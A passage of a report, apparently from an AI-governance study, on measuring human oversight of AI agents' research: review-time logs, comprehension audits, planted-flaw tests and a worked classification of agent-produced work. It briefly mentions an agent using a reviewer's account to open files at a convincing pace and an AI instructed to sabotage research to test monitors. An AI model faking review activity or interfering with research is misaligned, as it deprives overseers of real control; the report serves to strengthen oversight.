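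The type of line matters as much as the reading speed. If software had generated 7,000 of the 12,000 lines, she would have needed to read only 5,000. She could have covered 48% of those 5,000 at 400 lines an hour, or all of them in five hours at 1,000 lines an hour. The assessor should therefore remove generated and copied files before calculating anything.

Repeating the calculation for a whole team is harder because companies tend to publish counts of changes rather than lines. If each change took five minutes to review, a person reviewing for six hours a day could handle 72. At that rate, the daily volumes that Wang and colleagues reported for Anthropic's main repository would have required 35 reviewers in May 2026 (about 2,500 changes) and at least 417 in September (more than 30,000). The five minutes are an assumption, and Anthropic doesn't claim that people read every line. But a company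 with a similar volume that claimed full human review would need to explain how its reviewers had enough time.

Bodkin and colleagues identified fleet accounts in open-source AI projects that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. In June 2026, reviewed AI pull requests from other accounts averaged about 770 lines. At that size, 300 pull requests would contain 231,000 lines and take 578 hours to read at 400 lines an hour, more than the roughly 520 hours in a full-time working quarter. Fleet accounts may submit smaller changes, but one busy account could still occupy a full-time reader.

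### What the available records miss

The calculation assumes that the six logged hours are accurate, but companies rarely record review time directly. An assessor usually has to infer it from records kept for other purposes.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time from opening a pull request to approving it | An approval that came too soon for a first reading | Reading done earlier, and time when nobody was working on it |
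| Files opened | That the reviewer never opened the file that decided the result | Whether they read it, and any copy they read in another program |
| Times of comments | When the reviewer was active | Silent reading, and comments an agent wrote |
| Reruns of experiments | That someone or something tested the result again | Who asked for the rerun, and whether a person examined the outcome |
| Calendar entries and chat messages | Discussion of the plan or results | Conversations that nobody recorded |

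The time from opening to approval is the easiest to collect, but also the easiest to misread. If a pull request was open for three days, the reviewer may have spent anywhere from ten seconds to three days on it. Adding these times together also overcounts when pull requests overlap. If a reviewer has 40 pull requests open from nine until three, the total is 240 hours of review in one day. The assessor should count each hour only once, however many pull requests were open during it.

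Comments are only a rough sign of attention, though the decline in comments per line in open-source AI projects is a reason for concern. Reruns deserve more weight, especially if the reviewer asked for a specific change, such as equal tuning for both methods, and then responded to the new result. A log of opened files is most useful for showing what the reviewer didn't open. If all her access to the raw results would have been logged and the log doesn't list her, she can't have checked them.

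### How time records can mislead

An idle screen can make an empty review look long. Tracking software can leave out periods without typing or mouse movement, but it will then also leave out time a researcher spends thinking about a graph or reading a printout. Time records also miss review done in conversation. For the two researchers who argued at a whiteboard, a clock in the review tool would record only the seconds before the final approval.

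Time records are useful for checking whether someone read the code (rung 2 on the ladder of review depth), but much less useful for checking whether someone judged the design (rung 4), because the decisive question may take only a minute.

Time records become less reliable once people know they are being judged on them. If a company requires ten minutes on every pull request, a hurried reviewer can open one and answer email until the time is up. An agent with access to her account could open each file at a convincing pace. Timesheets are even easier to pad, which would also have been a risk if US audit firms had been required to publish their partners' hours. A minimum time also makes honest reviewers spend time on trivial changes that they could have spent studying difficult ones.

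Detailed tracking can also capture staff's private messages, and researchers who feel watched may avoid the tools that record them or leave for another employer. Chan and colleagues nevertheless recommend that companies track how researchers divide their time, and that outside organisations build software for this. They consider such tracking one of the more feasible ways to start measuring how automation affects oversight. They acknowledge that continuous monitoring of humans is neither practical nor "socially acceptable", though it is feasible for AI agents. They also acknowledge that privacy may be a reason to share some measures only with auditors or a few officials.

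A company can get most of the benefit with much less intrusion by logging who opens the work instead of recording researchers' screens. For example, the system that stores an experiment's results can record who opened them. Researchers could also keep a simple diary of their review time for two weeks each quarter. A diary only gives an estimate, like Manager 2's testimony, but the assessor can compare it with how much work each person approved.

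### Using time as a trigger

Time records are most useful for deciding which reviews to inspect. The thresholds below are this report's own proposal, and each team should adjust them to its own code. The assessor first counts the lines a reviewer approved in a week, excluding generated and copied files, and divides that count by the hours the reviewer could have spent reviewing them.

If a review ran faster than 1,000 lines an hour, the company should not claim that a person read all the code unless it has evidence of earlier reading or of lines that needed little attention. This limit is generous, because applying the AI assistant's time saving to the Cisco study's upper limit of 500 lines an hour gives only about 835. Between 400 and 1,000, the assessor should ask for the reviewer's notes and compare a few of them with the work. Below 400, the assessor still needs to inspect a small random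 sample, because otherwise anyone could avoid inspection by leaving files open for longer.

The company should keep these figures out of performance reviews and not set a minimum time for approval. A reviewer whose pace triggers an inspection has not necessarily done anything wrong, and the assessor should first ask her what she did with the time. The reviewer who approved 12,000 lines in six hours might reply that she spent four hours comparing the raw results of two training runs and two hours reading the 800 lines that determined the comparison. If the access logs and her notes support this, the assessor can credit her with checking the findings, while recording that nobody read most of the code.

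## Testing whether reviewers understand what they approved

Access logs and notes can show that a researcher opened the right results, but not that she understood them. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes the same problem among airport security officers. When screening procedures changed, officers at nine airports signed a statement that they had read the change. Officers said this did not ensure that they understood how to apply it. Someone has to ask a reviewer questions or set her a task to find out what she understands.

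### How using AI affects understanding

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python code library that none of them had used. A random half had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without using AI.

The 26 people with the assistant averaged 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than those without it, a difference of 0.738 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about one experiment in a hundred (p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The group with AI was not significantly faster. The score gap was largest on debugging, the skill a reviewer needs to find out why an agent's code is wrong.

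The average hides large differences in how people used the assistant. After watching screen recordings, the researchers identified six patterns.

| How participants used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
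| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI find or check for errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The two people with the highest average let AI write the code, and so did the four who averaged 39%. The groups are tiny and participants chose their own approach, so the table can't prove that asking questions raised the scores, but it does show that someone can understand code that AI wrote.

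Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) came closer to a reviewer's situation in *(Im)Paired Programming* by asking people about their own code. They had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited the code directly and let them accept or reject its edits. The others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Students with the agent met more of the game's requirements but scored much lower on questions about the code they had just submitted (d above 0.80). Students who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less.

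With the agent, novices submitted code as accurate as experts' code but understood it less well, so good work is poor evidence that the person who submitted it understands it. However, some of the comprehension questions tested memory for details that a reviewer could look up. Agent users did worse on three of the four types of question, but not on questions about how the website would behave if someone changed a piece of the code, which are perhaps the closest to what a reviewer needs to know.

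Developers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that when they programmed with AI, they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. None of these studies tested researchers at a leading AI company, who know their field far better than the participants knew Trio.

### How a comprehension audit would work

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing such researchers through comprehension audits. If the people responsible for a contribution can't explain it to independent auditors, the company would have to hold back anything that depends on it.

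The auditors would work inside the company for months, with access to its code, documents and plans, and would need the expertise of the researchers they examine. They might choose a contribution at random, because it is important or new, or because the records suggest that nobody reviewed it closely. They would study it without telling the people responsible. At this stage they could drop the audit and give written reasons, unless they had chosen the contribution at random.

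The auditors then notify the team, and the company proposes who will attend. The auditors can call in anyone else who had a substantial part in the work. The meeting must follow soon enough that the team doesn't have time to learn what it should already have known. If the team misses the deadline, the contribution goes on hold until the meeting takes place.

The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis and might last up to ninety minutes. The contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must also say when an answer depends on something they learned after finishing the work. A live meeting makes the AI rule easier to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first online pilot, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and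 about 25% did so in the next pilot despite warnings.

The auditors expect deeper understanding of some subjects than of others. The example questions in the last column are based on the agent's 40-change comparison of two training methods.

| Tier | Subjects | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, the behaviour of the code, and how the team made its decisions | How many tuning attempts did each method get, and why? |
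| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results | How does the new method's lead compare with the normal variation between runs? |
| Limited | The inner workings of the model and the root causes of its behaviour | Is there a generally accepted explanation for why the new method works? |

It makes sense to expect little of reviewers on the last subject, because nobody fully understands why large models behave as they do. The lower standard for findings is harder to justify in classifying research, because other teams will rely on the findings and may never look at the code.

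A team passes if at least one contributor can answer adequately on every important aspect. A gap in a less important area leads to a conditional pass, with a deadline for closing it. A team fails if it has even one critical gap.

The contributors can ask for corrections to a draft report and appeal the final one. A review board hears the appeal and should rely mainly on the original meeting, so that the team doesn't gain time to study. After a failure, the company must pause the release, even for internal use, of every system that depends on the contribution until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. The pause continues during an appeal. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything.

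No frontier AI developer is known to have run a pilot. Bodkin and colleagues call the grading rules immature and want to refine them through real use.

### What counts as a failure of understanding

Two fictional cases, which Bodkin and colleagues generated with Claude and then edited, show how much understanding they require. In one, agents wrote about 70% of a program that tests many versions of a model and passes the best to other teams. The software tests passed and someone reviewed every pull request. At the audit, the team lead explains the design well and says that the program ignores any run that stops early. A colleague checks the code and finds that it instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore win, nobody in the room knows whether one already has, and the team fails the audit.

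In the other case, an engineer saw a strange benchmark result, reran the benchmark and reported the second result. He admits he can't justify discarding the first. The team passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because the engineer knows what happened and can discuss the weakness.

By this standard, the person who approved the agent's 40 changes would probably fail if she didn't know about the unequal tuning. If she knew but wrongly believed it was harmless, she might pass. An audit can therefore show that a person followed the research without showing that the research is sound.

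The standard also applies to the team as a whole, so the person who directed the agent might answer every question while the person who approved the work says nothing. A team-wide standard is reasonable if the aim is to make sure somebody understands each system, but an assessor who wants to know whether a particular approval was real should put some of the questions to the approver alone.

### How many audits it takes to find a problem

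Auditors can't examine everything, so they need to know how many random audits are likely to reveal a problem. Suppose that a share *f* of a company's contributions would fail. A randomly chosen contribution then has a chance of 1 − *f* of passing. If the audits are independent, the chance that all *n* of them pass is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times. In every other case the auditors find at least one failure, so:

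Chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that 17 audits all pass is 0.75^17, or about 0.8%, so the auditors have a 99.2% chance of finding a failure. With 16 audits, the chance is just under 99%. If only 5% would fail, the chance of finding a failure in 17 audits is 58%, and it takes 90 audits to reach 99%. Bodkin and colleagues give the number of audits for three failure rates.

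| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Audits are independent if the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next. Selecting contributions at random from across a large company comes close to this, even if all the failures are in one team, but choosing a team first does not. Suppose a company has four equally productive teams, and one has stopped reading its agents' work, so that all its contributions would fail an audit and everyone else's would pass. Seventeen audits spread randomly across the company would almost certainly find a failure. If the auditors did all 17 in one randomly chosen team, they would have only a 25% chance of finding one.

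The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they missed half, a true failure rate of 25% would look like 12.5%, and they would need 35 audits instead of 17 for a 99% chance of finding at least one. A clean record is also limited evidence that failures are rare. If 10% of contributions would fail, 22 audits would find no failures about one time in ten.

One failure proves that a problem exists but doesn't show how common it is. An assessor should estimate the rate using only the audits chosen at random, since auditors choose many of the other cases because they look suspicious.

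Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits. They expect it to take two full-time auditors about three months, or 1,000 hours between them, and the company's staff about 150 hours. This doesn't include the time to train the auditors and give them access. Each audit would therefore take about 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours. At the same rate, 90 audits would take about 4,100 auditor hours, roughly a year's work for two people. A large AI company could easily pay for this, but it would be harder to find auditors who understand frontier research well enough and don't already work for one of the few companies that do it.

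### Objections to the audit

Cramming is a more serious problem for classification than for safety. If a team studies its agent's work in the days before an audit, someone at the company now understands it, which is much of what a safety team wants. But the same team may have approved the work without reading it, and passing the audit would make that approval look like a real review. Short notice and unexpected follow-up questions would expose memorised answers, but a capable researcher might still be able to learn a modest piece of work in two or three days.

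Auditors are supposed to look for evidence that the team understood the work when it approved it. A change the reviewer made to the plan before the main runs, or a question she asked the agent about its baseline, would be better evidence than a fluent answer months later. Auditors who wait too long can also wrongly conclude that a reviewer never understood an experiment, because someone who understood it in March may have forgotten much of it by September. An audit meant to classify work should take place within weeks of the approval.

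Auditors may also be reluctant to fail a company that pays them or can end their access. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory audits by outsiders the company doesn't choose, with another body checking the auditors. Neither Anthropic's plan to embed outside evaluators nor a similar commitment from OpenAI includes testing what staff understand. Until an outside body can require the audits, readers should treat a company's pass rate with some suspicion, especially if the company doesn't publish how many audits were random.

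Auditors may overrate confident speakers and underrate people who are nervous or working in a second language. The proposal asks auditors to allow time, repeat each answer in their own words and check that they understood it. In the pilot, two auditors would grade each meeting separately before comparing notes, with a target of at least 90% agreement. But they could agree because they both favor confident speakers. A practical task seems a better safeguard, such as asking a contributor to find the code that handles unfinished runs, or to predict the effect of changing a setting and then try it.

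### Planting errors for reviewers to find

A company can also test reviewers by planting an error in the work they review and recording whether they catch it. Airports have long done this because real weapons are so rare that X-ray screeners get little practice and almost no feedback. A system called threat image projection adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that under EU rules, screeners at many airports who detect too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. US officers who miss a monthly target must also retrain. GAO notes that role players test them too, by trying to carry prohibited items through checkpoints.

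Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands was a planted-error test of this kind. For research, a company could give reviewers an agent's report with a deliberately unfair comparison and see who objects. This would show what reviewers do on an ordinary day, whereas an audit shows what they can explain when they know they are being examined. If a team's reviewers caught only six of twenty planted flaws, the company should give little weight to the team's other approvals. The company would need to record every planted flaw and remove it before anyone relied on the result.

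The planted flaws also have to be realistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the projected threats. But when 51 screeners from that airport rated a sample of the images, they judged 34% to contain a visible artefact or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images with loose items in a tray and 8% for those with a bag or suitcase. Screeners who learn to recognise fakes may detect them more often than real threats, and researchers could similarly learn to recognise planted flaws. The organisers can make mistakes too. According to GAO, the US screening agency found deficiencies in its own covert testing process in 2015.

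Chan and colleagues propose a related experiment in which an AI system in a controlled environment follows instructions to interfere with research. The company measures how often its oversight catches the interference. That rate includes interference caught by automated monitors, so a high rate wouldn't show that any human reviewer had noticed anything.

They also suggest tracking real defects. A company would sample code and analyses that AI produced, record how each was reviewed, and compare how many defects appeared later and how long they took to find. If work with human approval had as many defects as work without it, the approvals probably add little. The comparison would have to account for companies sending their riskiest work to human reviewers. Like a count of reverts, it also works better for code than for research findings, where defects are harder to define and slower to appear.

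### Asking authors to explain their work on video

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, has introduced a test that takes much less effort. Every submission to its 2027 meeting needs a video in which an author explains the paper. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says this is because AI tools have made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

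STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a video of about 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one listed author appears on screen. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides or edit the video, but a human author has to give the talk. The organisers treat a paper as withdrawn if its video doesn't arrive by the deadline. They publish the papers but not the videos, so only a paper's reviewers can judge the explanation.

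The video requirement covers far more work than audits could. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, and watching one video for each would take 555 to 833 hours. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because of a poor talk.

A video can expose authors who can't explain their paper at all, and having to make one may discourage some from submitting. But viewers can't ask follow-up questions, and an author can rehearse a script that AI helped write. The team lead in the fictional audit would have made a good video, because his first answers about the design were correct. An AI developer could combine the two methods by asking for a five-minute recording about each contribution and then questioning a random sample of the people who made the recordings.

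### Why passing doesn't settle who did the work

STOC's *Call for Papers* requires all listed authors to be human and to take responsibility for the paper. It separately requires them to disclose substantive use of AI. An author who understands a proof well enough to give an excellent talk about it should therefore still disclose that an AI system found it, if one did.

A reviewer's understanding of an agent's research, like her sign-off, doesn't make the work human, even if she can explain every line. It supports a claim of human supervision if she had it before approving the work and could still have changed the result. If she gained it afterwards, the company can truthfully say that a person now understands the research, but the work remains autonomous. Failing an audit doesn't show who did the work either, since a researcher may be unable to explain code she wrote by hand two years ago.

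## Classifying a month of work: a worked example

A single label such as "human" or "supervised" can't show whether a researcher designed an experiment, checked it afterwards or merely approved it. An assessor can separate these cases by filling in two fields for each contribution, a production field for who did the work and a review field for how deeply a person examined it.

### A procedure with two fields

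The procedure below is this report's own proposal and combines the steps from the earlier sections.

1. Group the month's changes into contributions according to the question they answer, and include failed experiments.
2. Fill in the production field from session logs, plans and messages, without looking at the approvals.
3. Draw a random sample of the contributions that agents produced.
4. For each sampled contribution, find out what a person examined and when. Record the rung on the ladder of review depth separately for the design, the code and the conclusion.
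5. Count how many meet a review standard that the company published beforehand, and scale the result up to the whole month.

To fill in the production field for mixed work, the assessor divides each contribution into the design, the execution (writing and running the code) and the conclusion. Each part belongs to whoever first supplied it, unless someone else replaced most of it. The main producer is whoever supplied at least two of the three parts. A one-line request doesn't count as a design. If the evidence is inconclusive, the assessor enters "unknown".

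This rule is crude, but an assessor's general impression would probably favour people. IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work* describes a survey of 155 IBM workers, who generally gave a human more credit than an AI for equivalent work.

In the example below, a review is adequate if a person with the power to reject the work verified the main finding (rung 3) or judged the design (rung 4) before anyone relied on the work.

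Suppose that on the last day of the month, a manager approves 100 of an agent's contributions in a minute without opening them. If any approval makes work human, the AI total falls by 100. The total doesn't change if separate fields record who produced the work and how it was reviewed, because the agent still produced it. The review also stays at rung 0. An approval can change only the review field, and only if someone examined the work.

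### Published schemes that separate the roles

The closest precedent comes from mathematics. *From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) classifies 24 AI-assisted results in information theory. It rates AI's part in finding each result separately from the checking of its reasoning. On the checking scale, A-0 means the reasoning has not been completely checked, A-1 means the authors have checked it, A-2 means an independent expert has checked it, and A-3 means a computer has verified a formal proof.

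Tian and Narayanan state the principle behind the two fields: "Human verification does not change the origin of the argument." They also hold that accepting responsibility for a paper does not show that its authors checked it. One author, Tan, reported that he had independently verified every statement and proof, so they assigned an A-1. Another, Papailiopoulos, described agents auditing one another and said he did not fully understand the proof, so they inferred an A-0. They left the checking level blank for 9 of the 24 results because the public accounts didn't establish what checking had taken place.

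Their scale measures whether a claim is well supported, which is not quite the same as whether a person supervised the work. A computer-verified proof gets the highest rating even if nobody has read it. It would be at rung 1 on the ladder of review depth, because the person relied on an automated check.

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, also rates results on two axes, autonomy and mathematical significance. Neither axis measures review. The autonomy levels are H (primarily human), C (collaboration) and A (essentially autonomous). Humans wrote the final version of every paper, but one paper is at level A because AI generated all its mathematical content.

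Feng and colleagues' agent returned 212 candidate solutions to 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mathematicians managed to grade 200 of these and found that only 13 correctly answered the intended question. This checking was essential for identifying the correct solutions, but it did not change the level. Feng and colleagues kept the results at level A because people had only corrected minor inaccuracies. They also publish "human-AI interaction cards", which list the main requests and responses in order and would be good evidence for the production field.

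Other schemes separate the roles less completely. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) includes intermittent human review as "an integral part" of its highest level of autonomy, so it has no level for a project that nobody inspected. IBM Research's questionnaire asks how much the human did relative to the AI, what the AI contributed, and who reviewed and approved the result. The last answer identifies the reviewer but does not show what that person examined. The questionnaire also relies on people answering honestly, and IBM's own developers were reluctant to tag AI-assisted code, some because they would be embarrassed if colleagues knew.

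Chan and colleagues want AI companies to record how they review AI-generated work. They warn that one company may count a quick glance as review while another requires a detailed audit, which would make the two companies' figures hard to compare.

### The calculation

A hypothetical AI developer completes 1,000 contributions in a month. People mainly produced 300 of them, and agents mainly produced the other 700, all of which a human approved. The AI share is 0% if any human approval makes a contribution count as human work, and 70% if only the main producer counts.

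An assessor draws 60 of the 700 approvals at random to estimate how many followed an adequate review. Of these, 24 meet the standard and 36 don't.

Share of the sample without adequate review = 36 ÷ 60 = 60%

Estimated number among the agents' contributions = 60% × 700 = 420

Share of all contributions = 420 ÷ 1,000 = 42%

Another random sample would have given a somewhat different result. A 95% interval shows the likely size of this error. If the assessor repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true figure. The Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, uses the share found (*p* = 0.6), the sample size (*n* = 60) and a constant for 95% confidence (*z* = 1.96):

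Interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

= (0.632 ± 0.128) ÷ 1.064

= 47.4% to 71.4%

Applied to the agents' 700 contributions, that is 332 to 500, or about 33% to 50% of the month's total.

| Class | Contributions | Share of the month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly produced by people | 300 | 30% | None, because the assessor classified them all |
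| Mainly produced by agents, with adequate review | 280 | 28% | 20% to 37% |
| Mainly produced by agents, without adequate review | 420 | 42% | 33% to 50% |

On Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, the 280 would generally fit level 4 and most of the 420 would fit level 5.

Some of the 36 failures may reflect poor records instead of poor review. If the assessor couldn't determine the review depth for 9 of them, the other 27 would represent 315 contributions, or 31.5% of the month's total. The company should then report that 42% of contributions lack demonstrated adequate review, and that the review depth is unknown for about a quarter of those.

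### Four contributions classified

| Contribution | Main producer | Review | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human design that an agent typed out | People | Rung 1 for the code | Human-produced, with AI execution |
| An agent's experiment that a researcher reran and corrected | Agent | Rung 4 for the design, rung 3 for the conclusion | Agent-produced, with adequate review |
| An agent's project that a person approved piece by piece | Agent | Rung 2 for the code, rung 0 for the design | Agent-produced, without adequate review |
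| Low-risk updates that merged on tests alone | Agent | Rung 1 at most | Agent-produced, without adequate review |

The researcher's four-page plan from an earlier section is the human design, and an agent turned it into code. She also interpreted the results, so she supplied two of the three parts and the work is mainly human. If the agent had also written the conclusion, it would have been the main producer. The review would still have been adequate, because she settled the design before the runs began.

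In the corrected experiment, the agent had tuned the new method far more than the current one. A researcher noticed this, reran both with equal tuning, and found that the new method's lead disappeared. She rewrote the conclusion before anyone used it. The conclusion is hers, but the agent did most of the design and nearly all of the execution. Her correction counts as strong evidence of review, but the agent is still the main producer.

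The agent's 40-change comparison, the piecemeal project, had the same flaw. A person read and approved each change, but nobody judged the comparison as a whole or tested the finding independently, so the 40 approvals together were not an adequate review.

The low-risk updates changed the version numbers of outside software over the month, and they merged when the tests passed. Leaving them unread may be sensible, but they belong in the same class as the piecemeal project because the classification is based on human involvement, not risk.

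### Errors in both directions

The choice of standard can change the result by more than the sampling error. The table shows invented counts for the same 60 sampled contributions under four standards.

| Standard for adequate review | Sampled contributions that meet it | Estimated share of the month without adequate review |
|---|---|---|
| Any human approval | 60 | 0% |
| A person read the change or examined it more deeply | 39 | 24.5% |
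| A person verified the finding or judged the design | 24 | 42% |
| A person read the code, verified the finding and judged the design | 6 | 63% |

Under the strictest standard, a project would count as unsupervised if a research lead had corrected its design but relied on tests to check the code. Moving from the third standard to the fourth reclassifies 18 sampled contributions, which represent 210 for the whole month.

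A looser standard makes autonomous work look supervised. If a human only had to read the changes, the piecemeal project would count as supervised, along with about 174 other contributions.

Tian and Narayanan prefer a strict approach for mathematics, in which the "weakest indispensable link" determines the overall assessment. This makes sense when deciding whether a theorem is proved, since one faulty step can invalidate it. A company that says its findings are verified should accept the same rule. The rule is too strict for a claim that a person supervised the work, because someone can direct a project without checking every part.

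Assessors also make mistakes. If a strict assessor wrongly failed one in five adequate reviews but caught every inadequate one, a finding of 42% would mean the true figure was 35%. If a lenient assessor wrongly passed one in five inadequate reviews and made no other mistakes, the true figure would be 52.5%. A larger sample wouldn't correct either error. Having a second assessor independently grade some of the same contributions would at least show how often the two disagree.

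The people who supply the evidence may also exaggerate or downplay AI's role. Feng and colleagues observe that mathematicians can gain publicity by overstating AI's contribution to their work. Chan and colleagues suggest that researchers at AI companies may try to protect their reputations by understating its role in important decisions. The production field should therefore be based on logs and dated plans where they exist, and on people's own accounts only where they don't.

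### What to ask of a published figure

Readers usually see only one number. Campbell (2026) sensibly put "leads" in quotation marks in the title *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, since the word covers both what the AI did and what people left to it. A reader should ask for the two fields separately, and for the method behind them. METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size, the framing and the level of detail in the questions.

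The table lists the figures to request, and how a company might distort each one if a rule set a limit on it.

| Figure | In the example | Pressure under a cap or threshold | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that agents produced | 70% | Put people's names on designs that agents drafted | Compare a sample of designs with the session logs |
| Share that agents produced without adequate review | 42% | Weaken the standard or invent review notes | Fix the standard beforehand and question the reviewers |
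| Sample size and interval | 60 of 700, 33% to 50% | Choose the sample size that gives the most convenient interval | Let an outsider choose the size and draw the sample |
| Contributions of unknown review depth | 9 of 60 | Keep fewer records, if "unknown" counts as reviewed | Count "unknown" as not reviewed |
| High-stakes work without adequate review | 7% | Reclassify important work as routine | List the high-stakes categories beforehand |

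The last figure matters because a version update and a new training method count equally toward the 42%. If 6 of the 36 inadequately reviewed contributions fed directly into the company's next model, they would represent about 70 in the month, or 7%. With so few cases, the interval runs from 33 to 141 contributions, so the assessor would do better to examine all the high-stakes work instead of a sample. Chan and colleagues also propose that companies keep a list of the actions their AI systems may take at each level of human approval, including none. Readers could see from such a list where the company doesn't expect any review.

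A cap on the share of work that agents produce would give companies a reason to pass off agents' designs as human, rather than to approve agents' work without properly reviewing it. A researcher could sign a plan that an agent had drafted, much as an engineer's name can appear on an agent's commit. This takes more effort than clicking "approve", and session logs could expose it, but outsiders rarely see those logs. A cap on work without adequate review seems better, because a company can comply by reviewing more of its work, which is presumably the rule's purpose.

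The wording of a threshold also affects how much work a company has reason to sample. Suppose a rule applies once more than 40% of a company's work is agent-produced without adequate review. The example's estimate of 42% is above the limit, but the interval extends well below it. If regulators had to show that the whole interval was above 40%, the company would benefit from a small sample. With the same failure rate in a sample of 15, the interval would run from 25% to 56%. If the company instead had to show that the whole interval was below 40%, it would have reason to sample more. A sample of 240 would narrow the interval to between 38% and 46%.

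Some proposed limits don't depend on these figures. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for laws on frontier AI. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) explains that they include a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, while Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. If the wait covered every such use of the model, no approval could shorten it. If lawmakers exempted supervised research, companies would again have a reason to collect approvals, and the law would need its own definition of an adequate review.
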